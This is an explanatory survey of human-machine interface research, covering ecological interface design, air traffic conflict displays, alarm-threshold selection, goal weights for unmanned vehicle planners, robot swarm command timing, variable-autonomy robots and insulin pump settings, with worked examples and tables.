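Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, wanted to help operators deal with events that no designer had foreseen. Rasmussen's laboratory in Denmark had reviewed 29 serious cases at nuclear plants and 100 air transport accidents, and attributed the errors behind them to unfamiliar situations that designers had not or could not have anticipated. Control-room designers usually picked a set of possible faults and displayed what an operator would need to diagnose each one, so the displays didn't cover faults that nobody had thought to include.

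Vicente and Rasmussen proposed displaying the relationships that hold whenever a plant is working properly, such as the conservation of mass and energy. Any fault, even one nobody foresaw, breaks at least one of these relationships. They called the approach ecological partly because it starts from the operator's working environment as well as their mind.

Suppose water flows into a tank at 12 liters a minute and out at 10. The tank should gain 2 liters a minute. If the level stays constant, either water is escaping or a meter is wrong. A conventional panel might show only the valve settings and the level, so the operator would have to work this out. An ecological display could draw the inflow and outflow as two bars on the same scale, joined by a line whose slope shows how fast the level should be changing. An operator who saw a steep line beside a steady level would know something was wrong,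 even before identifying the fault.

The same approach can show which settings are possible. Suppose the water enters the tank at 20 degrees and passes a heater with a maximum power of 21 kilowatts. Warming a liter of water by one degree takes about 4.19 kilojoules, so once the temperature has settled,

*T* = 20 + 14.3 *P*/*F*,

where *T* is the temperature in degrees, *P* the heater's power in kilowatts and *F* the flow in liters a minute.

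| Flow (liters a minute) | Power needed for 40 degrees | Highest temperature the heater can maintain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 kW | 50 degrees |
| 15 | 21 kW | 40 degrees |
| 20 | 28 kW | 35 degrees |
| 30 | 42 kW | 30 degrees |

An operator who wants 20 liters a minute at 40 degrees could turn the heater all the way up and wait, not knowing that it can't heat that much water to that temperature. A display that drew the heater's limit as a boundary would show that the two goals conflict before the operator touched anything. It would also show that raising the flow lowers the temperature, which the flow valve does not show.

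### Three ways of controlling a process

Vicente and Rasmussen drew their design principles from Rasmussen's distinction between skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behavior. A skilled operator makes smooth movements without thinking about each one. An operator following a rule sees a familiar cue and takes the action that goes with it. When neither is enough, the operator has to reason from knowledge of how the system works, which is slow and prone to error. Vicente and Rasmussen wanted interfaces to support all three without making people think harder than the task requires.

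To support skill, they recommended letting operators act directly on the objects in the display, and grouping those objects so that operators can learn to combine small movements into larger ones. To support rules, each cue should correspond consistently to one of the constraints that govern the process. To support reasoning, the display should show the whole plant at several levels. For a water plant, the top level would be its purpose (a certain flow at a certain temperature), the middle levels would be the flows of mass and energy and functions such as heating and pumping, and the bottom level would be the individual pumps and valves and their locations.

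Vicente and Rasmussen's example of a misleading cue comes from Three Mile Island. The operators judged how much water the cooling system held by the level in one part of it, the pressurizer. That level was a reliable guide under normal conditions but not once the water had reached its boiling point and formed steam, and the operators wrongly concluded that there was plenty of water. Vicente and Rasmussen thought the control room should have shown directly that the water had reached its boiling point, so that an operator could respond correctly without working through the physics.

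Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledged that the approach has limits. Designers can't display relationships they don't understand or quantities that nobody can measure or calculate. Sensors are also imprecise. If each flow meter on the tank can be wrong by half a liter a minute, an apparent loss of one liter a minute may be only measurement error. They said it would take experiments to find out how well people could use such displays with imperfect data.

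### The DURESS experiments

Vicente and Rasmussen described a first test of the idea using DURESS, a simulated water plant with two reservoirs. One display showed only the plant's component settings and the variables the operator was supposed to control. The other added higher-level information. *What does an ecological interface look like* (2018) explains that Vicente organized the ecological display for DURESS around balances of mass and energy.

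Experts in the relevant theory and novices watched the plant through each display for 25 to 30 seconds at a time. In some trials the plant worked normally, in some it had one fault, and in others its readings changed at random in ways that broke the laws of physics. After each trial, participants tried to recall the final value of every variable and identify the plant's state. They had no training in running the plant or diagnosing faults, and the experimenters never told them whether they were right.

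People diagnosed the plant's state better with the fuller display, but mainly the experts benefited. Those who diagnosed accurately also tended to remember the higher-level variables well, while memory for the component settings was not significantly related to diagnosis. In the random trials, the fuller display looked the same as in the other trials but its values made no physical sense, and people remembered significantly less. This helped rule out the possibility that the fuller display was simply easier to memorize.

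This is reasonable evidence that the added information helped people who understood it. It is weaker evidence for ecological design as a whole, because Vicente and Rasmussen tested only its principle for supporting reasoning. One display also showed more information than the other, so a plain list of the same extra numbers might have helped as much as the graphics. The participants watched the plant without controlling it, and someone who can diagnose a fault may still choose the wrong setting in response.

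Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledged that the benefit might not extend beyond theoretical experts, and planned to give novices long practice on one display or the other. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* describes a six-month study of this kind, which used a version of the plant called DURESS II to compare an ecological display with a traditional diagram of pipes and instruments. Participants started the plant up, tuned it, shut it down, and dealt with routine and unusual faults.

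*Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces* (Borst, Visser and colleagues, 2019) reports that students in the six-month research gained skill and knowledge from the ecological display, but did not all learn the same things. Some learned only superficially, because they did not think about what the display showed, and came to depend on it. The students had no initial training, so they had to discover how to use the display on their own. The researchers judged what students knew partly from written "control recipes", in which students explained how they ran the plant. Borst and colleagues warn that hindsight may have distorted these accounts.

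The superficial learning may be a side effect of what makes the display easy to use. An operator who can keep a tank steady by keeping a line horizontal has little need to ask what the line stands for. Vicente and Rasmussen saw this as an advantage, because an operator following simple cues could act as if reasoning from the physics. That is an advantage while the display works, but if a sensor fails and the line becomes wrong, the operator needs to understand how the tank behaves without relying on the line.

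### Aircraft, cars and helicopters

In 1992, Vicente and Rasmussen considered it an open question whether their principles would work outside industrial plants. Designers have since tried them on vehicles, including in a flight display by Amelink and colleagues. The display drew on autopilots that work with an aircraft's potential energy, which comes from height, and its kinetic energy, which comes from speed. If an aircraft flying at 190 knots descended 500 feet without losing energy to drag, its lost potential energy would become kinetic energy and it would speed up to about 218 knots.

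The relationship between height and speed is easy to overlook when separate instruments show them. A display that linked the two might have shown the captain at Strasbourg why his airspeed was too high, though he might have missed it, as he missed the amber warning about his descent rate.

*Design and Evaluation of Ecological Interface of Driving Warning System* reports an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which drivers made more accurate and confident judgments with a driver-assistance display based on ecological principles than with a traditional one. Drivers who had only a short time to look also understood the situation faster. *Ecological design of augmentation improves helicopter ship landing maneuvers* reports better landings with visual aids based on such principles. These studies suggest that the principles can work in vehicles, but each compared particular displays, so a poorly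 chosen ecological display could still do worse than a good conventional one. In *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* (2014), researchers who had built such displays wrote that their own and others' work had raised several usability concerns.

### Seeing the effect before choosing the setting

Preview, which designers also call feedforward, is information about what an action would do, shown before the operator takes it. The simplest form is a label, such as "km/h" beside the delivery drone's number. A display can also mark which settings would be safe, or simulate the effect of a particular setting, as the predictor display for the heated-water factory did. Each gives the operator more information than the last but depends on a more complete model of the machine and its surroundings, so it can be wrong in more ways.

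A display for air traffic controllers illustrates how a preview can help. In a simplified example, aircraft A is flying north at 300 knots and can fly at 250 to 350 knots. Aircraft B is 40 nautical miles west and 30 nautical miles north of A, flying east at 400 knots. The controller must keep them at least 5 nautical miles apart, but at their present courses and speeds they will reach the same point in six minutes.

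An ordinary radar screen shows the two aircraft as symbols, with labels for details such as speed. To choose an instruction, the controller has to imagine where both aircraft would be several minutes after each possible change. The screen shows whether the instruction worked, but only as the aircraft get closer.

Borst and colleagues describe a redesigned screen with a "solution space diagram", a ring around aircraft A. Direction from the center stands for heading, and distance from the center stands for speed. The ring covers only the speeds that A can fly. A shaded triangle marks every combination of speed and heading that would bring A too close to aircraft B. An arrow from the center shows A's current speed and heading. In this example its tip is inside the triangle, so the controller has to find an instruction that would move it out.

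The triangle comes from simple geometry. Let **r** be the position of B as seen from A, and let **v**_A and **v**_B be their velocities. From B's point of view, A moves at **v**_A − **v**_B. The two aircraft come within a distance *d* of each other if the angle between this relative velocity and **r** is less than

arcsin(*d*/|**r**|),

which here is arcsin(5/50), or about 5.7 degrees. The closest distance between them is 50 nautical miles times the sine of the angle. If A could change course or speed instantly and B kept flying straight, the controller's options would include these:

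| Instruction to aircraft A | Closest distance to B (nautical miles) | Far enough apart? |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | No |
| Slow to 250 knots | 4.2 | No |
| Speed up to 350 knots | 3.8 | No |
| Turn 10 degrees left | 3.2 | No |
| Turn 10 degrees right | 3.0 | No |
| Turn 20 degrees left, passing behind B | 6.6 | Yes |
| Turn 20 degrees right, passing in front of B | 5.7 | Yes |

Changing speed alone can't solve the problem, because A can't fly slowly enough or fast enough. The controller could see this at once in the diagram, where the triangle would cover every speed available on A's present heading. The diagram can also show why controllers often send the slower of two aircraft behind the faster one. In this case, doing so gives more room for the same size of turn.

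Software could instead recommend a single turn, which would be quicker to follow. Borst and colleagues argue that a recommendation may fail when its assumptions do not hold, while a display of all the possibilities lets the controller find another solution. For instance, a controller might know that a storm rules out the recommended turn. The diagram also depends on assumptions, and a controller who treats the unshaded area as guaranteed to be safe could be wrong if B turns.

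### What remains when the preview is gone

Borst and colleagues tested whether training with the diagram would help people after they stopped using it. They taught 16 aerospace students five rules of thumb for resolving conflicts between aircraft. Half the students then practiced with the diagram and half with ordinary radar. After the training, both groups used ordinary radar. The experiment took two days, and the students talked aloud as they worked so that the researchers could follow their reasoning.

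In the final sessions, the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they detected and resolved conflicts. With only eight people in each group, a simple comparison would have a good chance of detecting only a very large difference, of about one and a half standard deviations, so the result doesn't rule out a lasting effect of the diagram. It also provides little evidence about how much the diagram helps controllers who still have it, as most users would.

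In their comments, the students who had trained with the diagram did reason more laboriously and pay more attention to goals beyond avoiding conflicts, and this also showed in how they directed the aircraft. Borst and colleagues concluded that such displays could help people in the early stages of building deep knowledge. That may be right, but the laborious reasoning could also mean that these students were struggling without a tool they were used to. Observing both groups for several more weeks would help distinguish these explanations, because deeper knowledge should eventually produce better decisions, while trouble adjusting should fade.

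### When showing more makes things worse

Extra information takes time to read and can distract an operator from something more important. *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* reviews an experiment by Jungk and colleagues on a new display for monitoring patients. Everyone in the control group correctly identified a case of blood loss, but three people with the new display did not. Eye tracking showed that participants relied mainly on the new display almost half the time, and eight did not use the traditional monitor at all when the new one was available.

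The difference between three failures and none could be due to chance if the groups were small. With ten people in each group, for example, a gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in five. Still, the result shows that people may prefer a new display and rely on it before anyone knows whether it helps them.

Jungk and colleagues responded by redesigning the display. They removed the temperature and fluid-management variables, which participants had rarely looked at, and moved the information of most interest to more prominent places. Eye tracking is a useful but risky guide for such changes. People may rarely look at a variable because it is unimportant, or because the emergency in which it matters did not occur during the experiment.

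Showing operators more information can also make them less careful. In Narayanan and Feigh's experiment, people who read a description of their AI agents accepted more suggestions without judging them any better. A clear display could have the same effect if it makes a machine seem more trustworthy than it is. The best remedy is probably to show information that helps the operator check a particular decision, such as the tank's inflow and outflow, rather than a general account of how often the tank leaks.

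Researchers disagree more deeply about how much an operator needs. Degani and colleagues wanted to remove any distinction that the operator's task doesn't require, whereas Vicente and Rasmussen wanted to show the workings of the whole plant, because no list of tasks will include an emergency nobody expected. Vicente and Rasmussen also discussed a rival approach, the operator function model, in which the display depends on the operator's current job. They thought it would probably suit work that follows set procedures, while their own approach would suit plants where unexpected events are a major threat. By this reasoning, a controller for a home heater can leave out most of what a nuclear control room should show. A machine that is simple to run but complicated when it fails, such as an airliner, needs both kinds of display and a quick way to switch between them.

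### What airliner certification requires

Regulators have turned some of these ideas into law. US rule 25.1302, adopted in 2013, covers the equipment that airliner pilots use from their seats. A working group had found that design characteristics can contribute to pilots' errors and had recommended more explicit requirements (Federal Register, 2013). The European rule has nearly the same wording (EASA, *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*).

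*Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, in the eCFR, requires a company to show that trained pilots can safely perform all the tasks associated with its equipment. Controls and information must be clear and usable in the time available. Where safety depends on it, pilots must be able to tell what effect their actions have had. Any equipment behavior that matters to the pilots' work must be "predictable and unambiguous", and pilots must be able to intervene. As far as practicable, the equipment must also help pilots manage errors that a company could reasonably expect in service. This last requirement excludes lapses in manual flying skill and reckless or malicious acts.

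The FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) gives optional guidance on meeting the rule. It interprets "predictable" to mean that pilots have enough information about what the system will do, after they act or the situation changes, to operate it safely. They don't have to know all of the system's internal logic. Kieras and Bovair had reached a similar conclusion about their control panel.

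The guidance also says that the position of a switch is not enough when pilots need to know how the system actually responded. The valve light at Three Mile Island, which showed only the command, would not have met this standard. If a system responds after a noticeable delay and pilots need to know this for safety, the panel must show that the response is pending. Pilots should get a clear indication of every mode change, including changes caused by a new phase of flight. The steps for turning a mode on or off should not depend on which mode the system is already in. The 737's approach mode, which blocked most of the usual ways of leaving it, would not have met this recommendation.

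The capture altitude that no display showed seems hard to reconcile with the rule, because pilots could not tell which of two results turning the dial would have. Whether the aborted takeoff at 40 knots conflicts with the rule is less clear, because the cockpit did display the autothrottle's mode and the rule concerns pilots trained to use the equipment. A company could argue that such pilots should be able to predict that the thrust levers will come forward again. Most of the pilots in Sarter and Woods's study had been trained but could not predict this. An inspector would therefore need to watch pilots in a simulator as well as read their manuals.

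The FAA expects more rigorous evidence for designs that are new, complex or closely connected to other systems. For new ways of managing displays, it says analysis alone is not enough and recommends simulation or flight tests. Before these tests, companies can try to predict errors with an industry method such as GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), which covers how a qualified crew might do the wrong thing or fail to do the right one in normal and abnormal conditions.

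The rule applies when a company seeks approval for an airliner design or a modification to one, so an already approved autopilot can stay in service for decades even if it is confusing. The rule also does not cover most other autonomous machines. For *Are Current Usability Methods Viable for Unmanned Surface Vehicles?*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine engineers and users of unmanned boats and watched some of them work. They concluded that current systems were poorly suited to beginners in changing conditions, where operators have to make quick decisions under uncertainty.

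### Matching displays to hidden effects

The evidence for these design principles is uneven. Showing that an operator lacked information is often easier than showing that a particular display would have supplied it in time.

| Principle | Hidden effect it addresses | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Show the current mode and signal every change | The effect depends on a mode | Strong that hidden modes cause errors, but weaker that signals prevent them, since pilots in Boeing's research missed many highlighted changes |
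| Draw the relationships and limits that connect variables | The setting also changes another variable | Moderate for diagnosing faults, with the benefit in the first DURESS experiment mainly for experts |
| Preview the result of a setting | The effect comes late or changes another variable | Strong in theory if the model is right, but weak on lasting benefits, with no significant difference among 16 students after training |
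| Show the measured result as well as the command | The expected effect never occurs | Strong in logic, with Three Mile Island as an example, but one accident can't show how many others it would prevent |
| Remove or play down what the operator doesn't need | None directly, but it makes signs of the others easier to notice | Suggestive, from one patient-monitoring display that did worse than the control |

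## Setting weights, thresholds and autonomy levels, 2000 to 2026

Turning a valve or a dial usually changes something the operator can check, even if the result takes a few minutes to appear. Some settings have no immediate effect because they determine how a machine will respond to future events. For example, a patient monitor sounds an alarm when a reading rises above a threshold. A nurse who raises the threshold while a patient is stable will notice no difference until the patient's condition changes, and perhaps not even then, because the reading may stay below the new threshold.

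### Why a good alarm threshold is hard to find

Meyer and Sheridan (2017), in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, asked when users can set a threshold correctly and when it is impossible for them to do so. They identified two obstacles, which are that the correct setting is hard to determine, especially because people react strongly to false alarms, and that the information needed to determine it is hard to collect.

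Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling events apart from noise, gives a formula for the best threshold. Suppose a machine gives each case a score *x*. Let *p* be the probability of an event, and let *f*₁(*x*) and *f*₀(*x*) be how likely that score is with and without one. An alarm is worth sounding if silence has the higher expected cost:

*p* × *f*₁(*x*) × cost of a miss > (1 − *p*) × *f*₀(*x*) × cost of a false alarm.

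The ratio *f*₁(*x*)/*f*₀(*x*) therefore has to exceed

β = [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × (cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss).

If the scores without an event follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and events shift that curve up by *d*, the best threshold is a score of

*c* = *d*/2 + ln(β)/*d*.

In a hypothetical factory, 1% of parts are faulty, missing a faulty part costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, and *d* is 2.5. With these values, β is 0.99 and the best threshold is about 1.25. The table shows the results of applying three nearby thresholds to 10,000 parts, 100 of them faulty.

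| Faulty parts detected | Threshold | Faulty parts missed | False alarms | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.66 | 20 | 482 | 2,482 |
| 90% | 1.22 | 10 | 1,104 | 2,104 |
| 95% | 0.86 | 5 | 1,943 | 2,443 |

The setting in the middle row is almost the best possible, but it gives the inspector twelve false alarms for every real one. An inspector who finds this unbearable can switch to the setting in the top row, which removes more than half of the false alarms but doubles the number of missed faults and raises the total cost by 18%.

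The inspector will notice the benefit long before the price. Suppose 100 parts come through each day. A standard calculation, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level of significance, gives about 290 good parts at each setting to confirm that false alarms have become rarer. That takes three days. Telling a 90% detection rate from an 80% one takes about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2)/0.1² ≈ 196

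faulty parts at each setting. With one faulty part in a hundred, that is roughly 20,000 parts, or 200 days, per setting. Someone would also have to find the faults the machine had missed, perhaps by inspecting every part a second time. The players of the simulated sugar factory at least saw the result of each choice on the next turn.

The formula assumes that people check every alarm. An inspector who has walked over to twelve good parts in a row may ignore the thirteenth alarm, so a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, could catch more faults if the inspector still trusts it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* found some justification for accepting more false alarms, because systems that miss events seemed to harm performance. In that experiment, a ratio of four false alarms to one miss improved people's accuracy and their performance on a second task. But because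 faults are rare in the factory, the ratio there is 110 to 1 at the best threshold and still 24 to 1 at the higher one, so the experiment is little help in choosing between the two thresholds.

Laboratory tests of how people set thresholds can also make the task easier than it is at work. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, people sorted intact products from faulty ones with the help of an automatic cue. They knew the probability of a fault and the payoff for each outcome, both of which a real inspector would have to estimate.

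Trying out different thresholds may not be enough either. In an experiment with a simulated spell-checker, 47 people edited passages while the experimenters varied how readily the tool flagged a word. The more helpful threshold depended on the editor's ability and the difficulty of the passage. For more able editors on the easier passages, the more sensitive threshold reduced errors by 30%. But people were not significantly more likely to prefer the threshold they had done better with.

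Meyer and Sheridan concluded that designers should analyze these difficulties before deciding how much to leave to the user. Users could still keep some control. In the factory example, the manufacturer could estimate the fault rate and the value of *d* from many customers' records, while the inspector probably has a better idea of what a missed fault costs. The inspector could therefore set a weight instead of a threshold, by entering how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss, and the system would calculate the threshold from that number.

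### Choosing goals for a team of unmanned vehicles

Weights are common in planning software. The program rates how well each possible plan meets each goal, multiplies each rating by that goal's weight, and adds up the results. It then proposes the plan with the highest total. Designers usually fix the weights in advance. Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012), in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, tested what happens when operators can change them during a mission.

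Their 30 participants, mostly students, each supervised three simulated aircraft and a boat that searched for targets, tracked them and, when the rules allowed, destroyed hostile ones. Participants couldn't give orders to a single vehicle. They could draw areas to search and accept, reject or modify the schedules the software proposed. The software could favor any of five goals:

- covering as much area as possible
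- searching or circling where the operator asked
- tracking known targets
- destroying hostile targets
- saving fuel

Ten participants had fixed weights, ten could select one goal at a time, and ten could select any combination. A selected goal had a weight of 1 and an unselected goal had a weight of 0.05. The exception was destroying hostile targets, which had a weight of 0 when unselected so that the software would not plan an attack without permission. The researchers let participants only turn goals on or off because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to its starting value.

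Even a control this simple can have effects that are hard to predict. When an operator made area coverage a priority, the vehicles ignored the search areas the operator had drawn and stopped actively tracking targets they had found. A selection can also have no effect. As a much simplified example, suppose only two plans are available. Plan A would cover 80% of the area and track 40% of the targets, and plan B would cover 50% and track 90%.

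| Goals selected | Score of plan A | Score of plan B | Plan proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.82 | 0.55 | A |
| Tracking | 0.44 | 0.93 | B |
| Both | 1.20 | 1.40 | B |

An operator who has selected tracking and then adds coverage gets the same plan as before and may conclude that the checkbox is broken. If a sliding weight replaced the checkbox, the plan would stay the same until coverage counted 1.67 times as much as tracking, and then the whole plan would change at once. The control does not show where that point is, because it depends on which plans are available.

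The three groups did not differ significantly in how much area they searched, how many targets they found, how long they tracked them or how many hostile ones they destroyed. People who could choose several goals rated their own performance and confidence highest. They also did better than those with fixed weights at relabeling targets when new intelligence arrived, which suggests that choosing goals kept them more involved.

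Being limited to one goal at a time had mixed effects. In one of the two missions, the orders changed every five minutes. People limited to one goal found the most targets of the three groups during the first five minutes, when the orders were to find new ones. But they changed the goal 28 times per 20-minute mission, compared with 12 times for people who could combine goals. Three of them also destroyed a hostile target when the orders forbade it, which nobody in the other groups did. Clare and colleagues thought the frequent switching had probably caused these violations. That is plausible, but if all 30 participants had been equally likely to break the rules, the three who did would all have been in the same group about 9% of the time.

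The software showed each proposed schedule beside the current one before the operator accepted it, and let operators test the effect of adding a task. This preview showed what the vehicles would do but not why. One participant complained that the planner left tasks unassigned while vehicles seemed idle. Another, who could combine goals freely, felt that "a lot is hidden from me in the decision making" and had tried to trick the planner into doing things. The training had lasted 45 minutes and deliberately covered only the basics, so these participants knew little about the planner's constraints. The researchers expected real operators to have similarly limited knowledge.

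They also describe an earlier experiment by Forest and others, in which six people planned missions and could adjust the weights of five factors in some versions of the software. The best plans, judged by mission time and target value, came from a version that didn't let them adjust anything, but participants trusted the adjustable software more. They had considered risk and other factors besides the two that the instructions emphasized, so their plans may have been better by their own standards. Six people are too few to settle much, but the experiment shows a problem with testing adjustable weights. If operators may choose the goals, a score based on the experimenter's goals will tend to make their choices look like mistakes.

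### Commands that come too early

The right command can still do harm if an operator gives it at the wrong moment. This is especially clear in robot swarms, in which many simple robots coordinate by reacting to their neighbors. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 people steered 40 simulated robots around a field to find targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it together, so it was important to keep the swarm together.

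To steer, the operator sent one heading to all the robots. Each robot misjudged the heading by a random amount, then corrected itself every two seconds by averaging its heading with those of neighbors within four meters. Suppose three robots are in a line, and the middle one can sense both others but the outer two can sense only the middle one. The table shows how many degrees each robot is from the ordered heading.

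| Seconds after the command | First robot | Middle robot | Last robot | Gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −30 | 0 | 60 | 90 |
| 2 | −15 | 10 | 30 | 45 |
| 4 | −2.5 | 8.3 | 20 | 22.5 |
| 6 | 2.9 | 8.6 | 14.2 | 11.3 |
| 8 | 5.8 | 8.6 | 11.4 | 5.6 |

The gap halves at each step, and after eight seconds the robots are moving almost together, about nine degrees off course. An operator who sees them scattering after two seconds may resend the heading to correct them. Each robot then makes a new error in reading the command, and the averaging has to start over. If the operator keeps doing this, the robots may drift more than four meters apart, too far to sense each other and settle on a common heading.

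Walker and colleagues used the term "neglect benevolence" for cases where waiting before giving a robot swarm a new command improves the result. Researchers who study robots that work independently usually assume instead that each robot does worse the longer its operator ignores it.

The experiment tested this indirectly. Participants searched once with no delay, once with a ten-second delay in each direction, and once with the same delay and a display that predicted where the robots would be.

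| | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading commands per mission | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| How well connected the swarm was | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

With a delay, people gave fewer commands and the swarm stayed better connected, which fits the idea that waiting lets a swarm settle. But people also found fewer targets, so the better connection did not make up for the delay. The predictive display seems to have helped, since the number of targets found with it was not significantly below the number found with no delay. However, the researchers compared each delayed condition only with the undelayed one, so the gain from 16.7 to 18.9 targets could be due to chance.

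A second command told the robots to keep a set distance from their neighbors, which held the swarm together. Timing mattered here too, because robots had trouble judging their neighbors' headings while adjusting their spacing. Operators who frequently used this command had swarms that were better connected but strayed further from the ordered heading than the swarms of operators who rarely used it. Both groups found about the same number of targets, so there was no single right moment to give the command.

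Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, proved that neglect benevolence exists for a class of simpler, linear systems and gave an algorithm for calculating the best time to act. They suggested that software could do this for operators, whose ability to estimate the best time is limited. People may not always need this help, since Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, found that they could learn to approximate the best timing when changing a swarm's shape. Displays that made the robots' progress toward agreement easy to see could improve people's performance.

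Another way to limit the damage is to weaken the operator's commands. Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall (2019), in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, simulated a swarm that chooses a site much as honeybees choose a nest. Robots explore, report what they find and gradually agree on a site. The operator can attract them with beacons. Weak beacons affected only robots that were already exploring nearby, while strong ones also sent out robots waiting at the base and made them ignore other sites.

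In one simulation, the operator tried to draw the robots to an excellent site without knowing that traps surrounded it. The swarm lost at least 80% of its robots with strong beacons and no more than 21% with weak ones. In another, a stubborn operator with bad information could use strong beacons to push the swarm into any site, but with weak beacons the swarm often chose the best site anyway. All of these operators were simulated, and all were wrong. An operator who knew about a danger that the robots could not sense would want strong beacons.

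### Learning when to take over

The amount of influence an operator should have can also change from minute to minute. Many robots therefore let the operator switch between autonomy levels, which determine how much the robot does by itself. The permissions people give software agents are similar settings. To choose a level well, an operator has to predict whether the robot or the person will handle the next step better.

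*Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (Chiou, Talha and Stolkin, 2023) studied how people get better with practice at operating a robot whose autonomy level can change. Twenty people guided a simulated robot through a maze-like disaster site to find a victim and come back. They could drive it with a joystick or click on a destination and let it navigate there itself. For half the participants, only the person could switch between these two levels of autonomy. For the rest, the robot could also switch when it was making slower progress than an expert would.

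The researchers gave people a reason to use both autonomy levels. For 30 seconds of each run, noise in the robot's laser scanner made it worse at driving itself. For another 30 seconds, the operator had to compare pictures of rotated objects, which made driving by hand harder. Everyone trained for 20 to 25 minutes and had to complete an obstacle course without a collision before starting. They then made the same trip five times. One experimenter, who had a lot of practice, made one run with each type of control for comparison.

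| | First run | Fifth run | Experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds, when only the person could switch | 291 | 280 | 273 |
| Seconds, when the robot could also switch | 292 | 282 | 272 |
| Switches, when only the person could switch | 4.7 | 3.0 | 4 |
| Switches, when the robot could also switch | 6.0 | 3.7 | 5 |
| Time spent in autonomous driving, when only the person could switch | 84% | 79% | 63% |
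| Time spent in autonomous driving, when the robot could also switch | 71% | 77% | 59% |

Both groups became significantly faster but were still slower than the experimenter after about 75 minutes, so they were not yet close to their best when they passed the obstacle course.

It is much less clear whether participants learned when to switch. Chiou and colleagues had predicted that people would switch less as they gained skill. The decrease was not significant when only the person could switch. When the robot could switch too, the decrease was significant only on a one-sided test, which did not consider the possibility of an increase. The experimenter, who was the fastest operator, switched more than the practiced participants and spent more time driving by hand, which also casts doubt on the prediction. Participants may have learned to leave the robot alone when they should have been learning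 when to step in, but the results of one expert who had helped design the experiment are not enough to show this.

The participants also knew that the noise and the pictures were coming, though not when. An operator at a real disaster site might first have to realize that the scanner was failing. Practice at switching levels would not necessarily teach operators to recognize the failure, just as practice on ordinary flights did not teach pilots about a rare mode change.

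### Insulin pumps that adjust themselves

Some people who set weights and thresholds for an automatic system are also the people it acts on. People with diabetes may wear an insulin pump, which delivers a steady background flow of insulin, called the basal rate, and extra doses called boluses. A February training course from Advocate Health (2026) defines several of the settings. The correction factor is how much one unit of insulin lowers blood sugar, and the glucose target is the level a correction dose is meant to reach. Active insulin time is how long a dose counts as still working. This setting helps prevent "stacking", in which a new dose adds to earlier ones that have not worn off.

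A simple calculator could combine these settings as follows:

correction dose = (glucose − target)/correction factor − insulin still active.

Suppose a wearer's glucose is 190 milligrams per deciliter, the target is 110 and the correction factor is 40. The first part of the calculation gives two units of insulin. The wearer also took three units two hours ago. If insulin wears off at a steady rate, the result depends on the active insulin time.

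| Active insulin time | Insulin still active | Correction dose |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 1.0 unit | 1.0 unit |
| 4 hours | 1.5 units | 0.5 units |
| 5 hours | 1.8 units | 0.2 units |

Shortening the insulin duration setting from four hours to three doubles this dose, though the insulin in the wearer's body lasts as long as before. Changing the setting alters how aggressively the pump doses, even though the setting appears to describe the body. The effect also depends on how recently the wearer took insulin. If the wearer had taken none for six hours, all three settings would give the same two units.

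Automated insulin delivery adds a glucose sensor to an insulin pump, along with an algorithm that adjusts the flow of insulin in real time. These systems still need input from the wearer, according to Advocate Health. They differ in how they calculate insulin doses and in which settings a user can adjust, so experience with one pump may mislead someone who moves to another.

A hypothetical insulin pump uses the programmed basal rate only in manual mode. In automatic mode, an algorithm sets the flow based on sensor readings and a glucose target. A wearer using automatic mode has high readings every morning and raises the basal rate from 0.8 units an hour to 1.0. The change has no effect in automatic mode, so the readings stay high and the wearer raises the rate again to 1.2. Two weeks later the sensor fails and the pump returns to manual mode, where it delivers 50% more background insulin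 than it would have at the original setting. By then the wearer may have forgotten the changes, and too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar.

Healio (2022) reported that researchers had proposed CARES (Calculate, Adjust, Revert, Educate and Sensor/Share), a scheme for clinicians who have to explain such differences. The table applies it to the hypothetical pump.

| Step | What the clinician works out | What the wearer of this pump should know |
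|---|---|---|
| Calculate | How the algorithm decides on the insulin flow | It uses the sensor and the glucose target |
| Adjust | Which settings the user can change to affect it | Change the target, since the basal rate does nothing in automatic mode |
| Revert | When to go back to ordinary pump settings | If the sensor fails, the programmed basal rate takes effect |
| Educate | The most important points to teach | Keep the basal rate safe for manual mode even when it is not in use |
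| Sensor/Share | How the sensor works and how to share its data | Know what to do when readings stop and who else can see them |

As with Kieras and Bovair's panel, a shallow explanation is enough, since the wearer only has to know which settings the algorithm uses and when. The "Revert" step is particularly useful because wearers can't learn it by practicing in automatic mode. A pump could also label the basal rate "manual mode only" on the screen where the wearer changes it. Healio reported that the researchers also recommended a help line staffed by someone experienced with diabetes devices, and a manufacturer's hotline for device failures.

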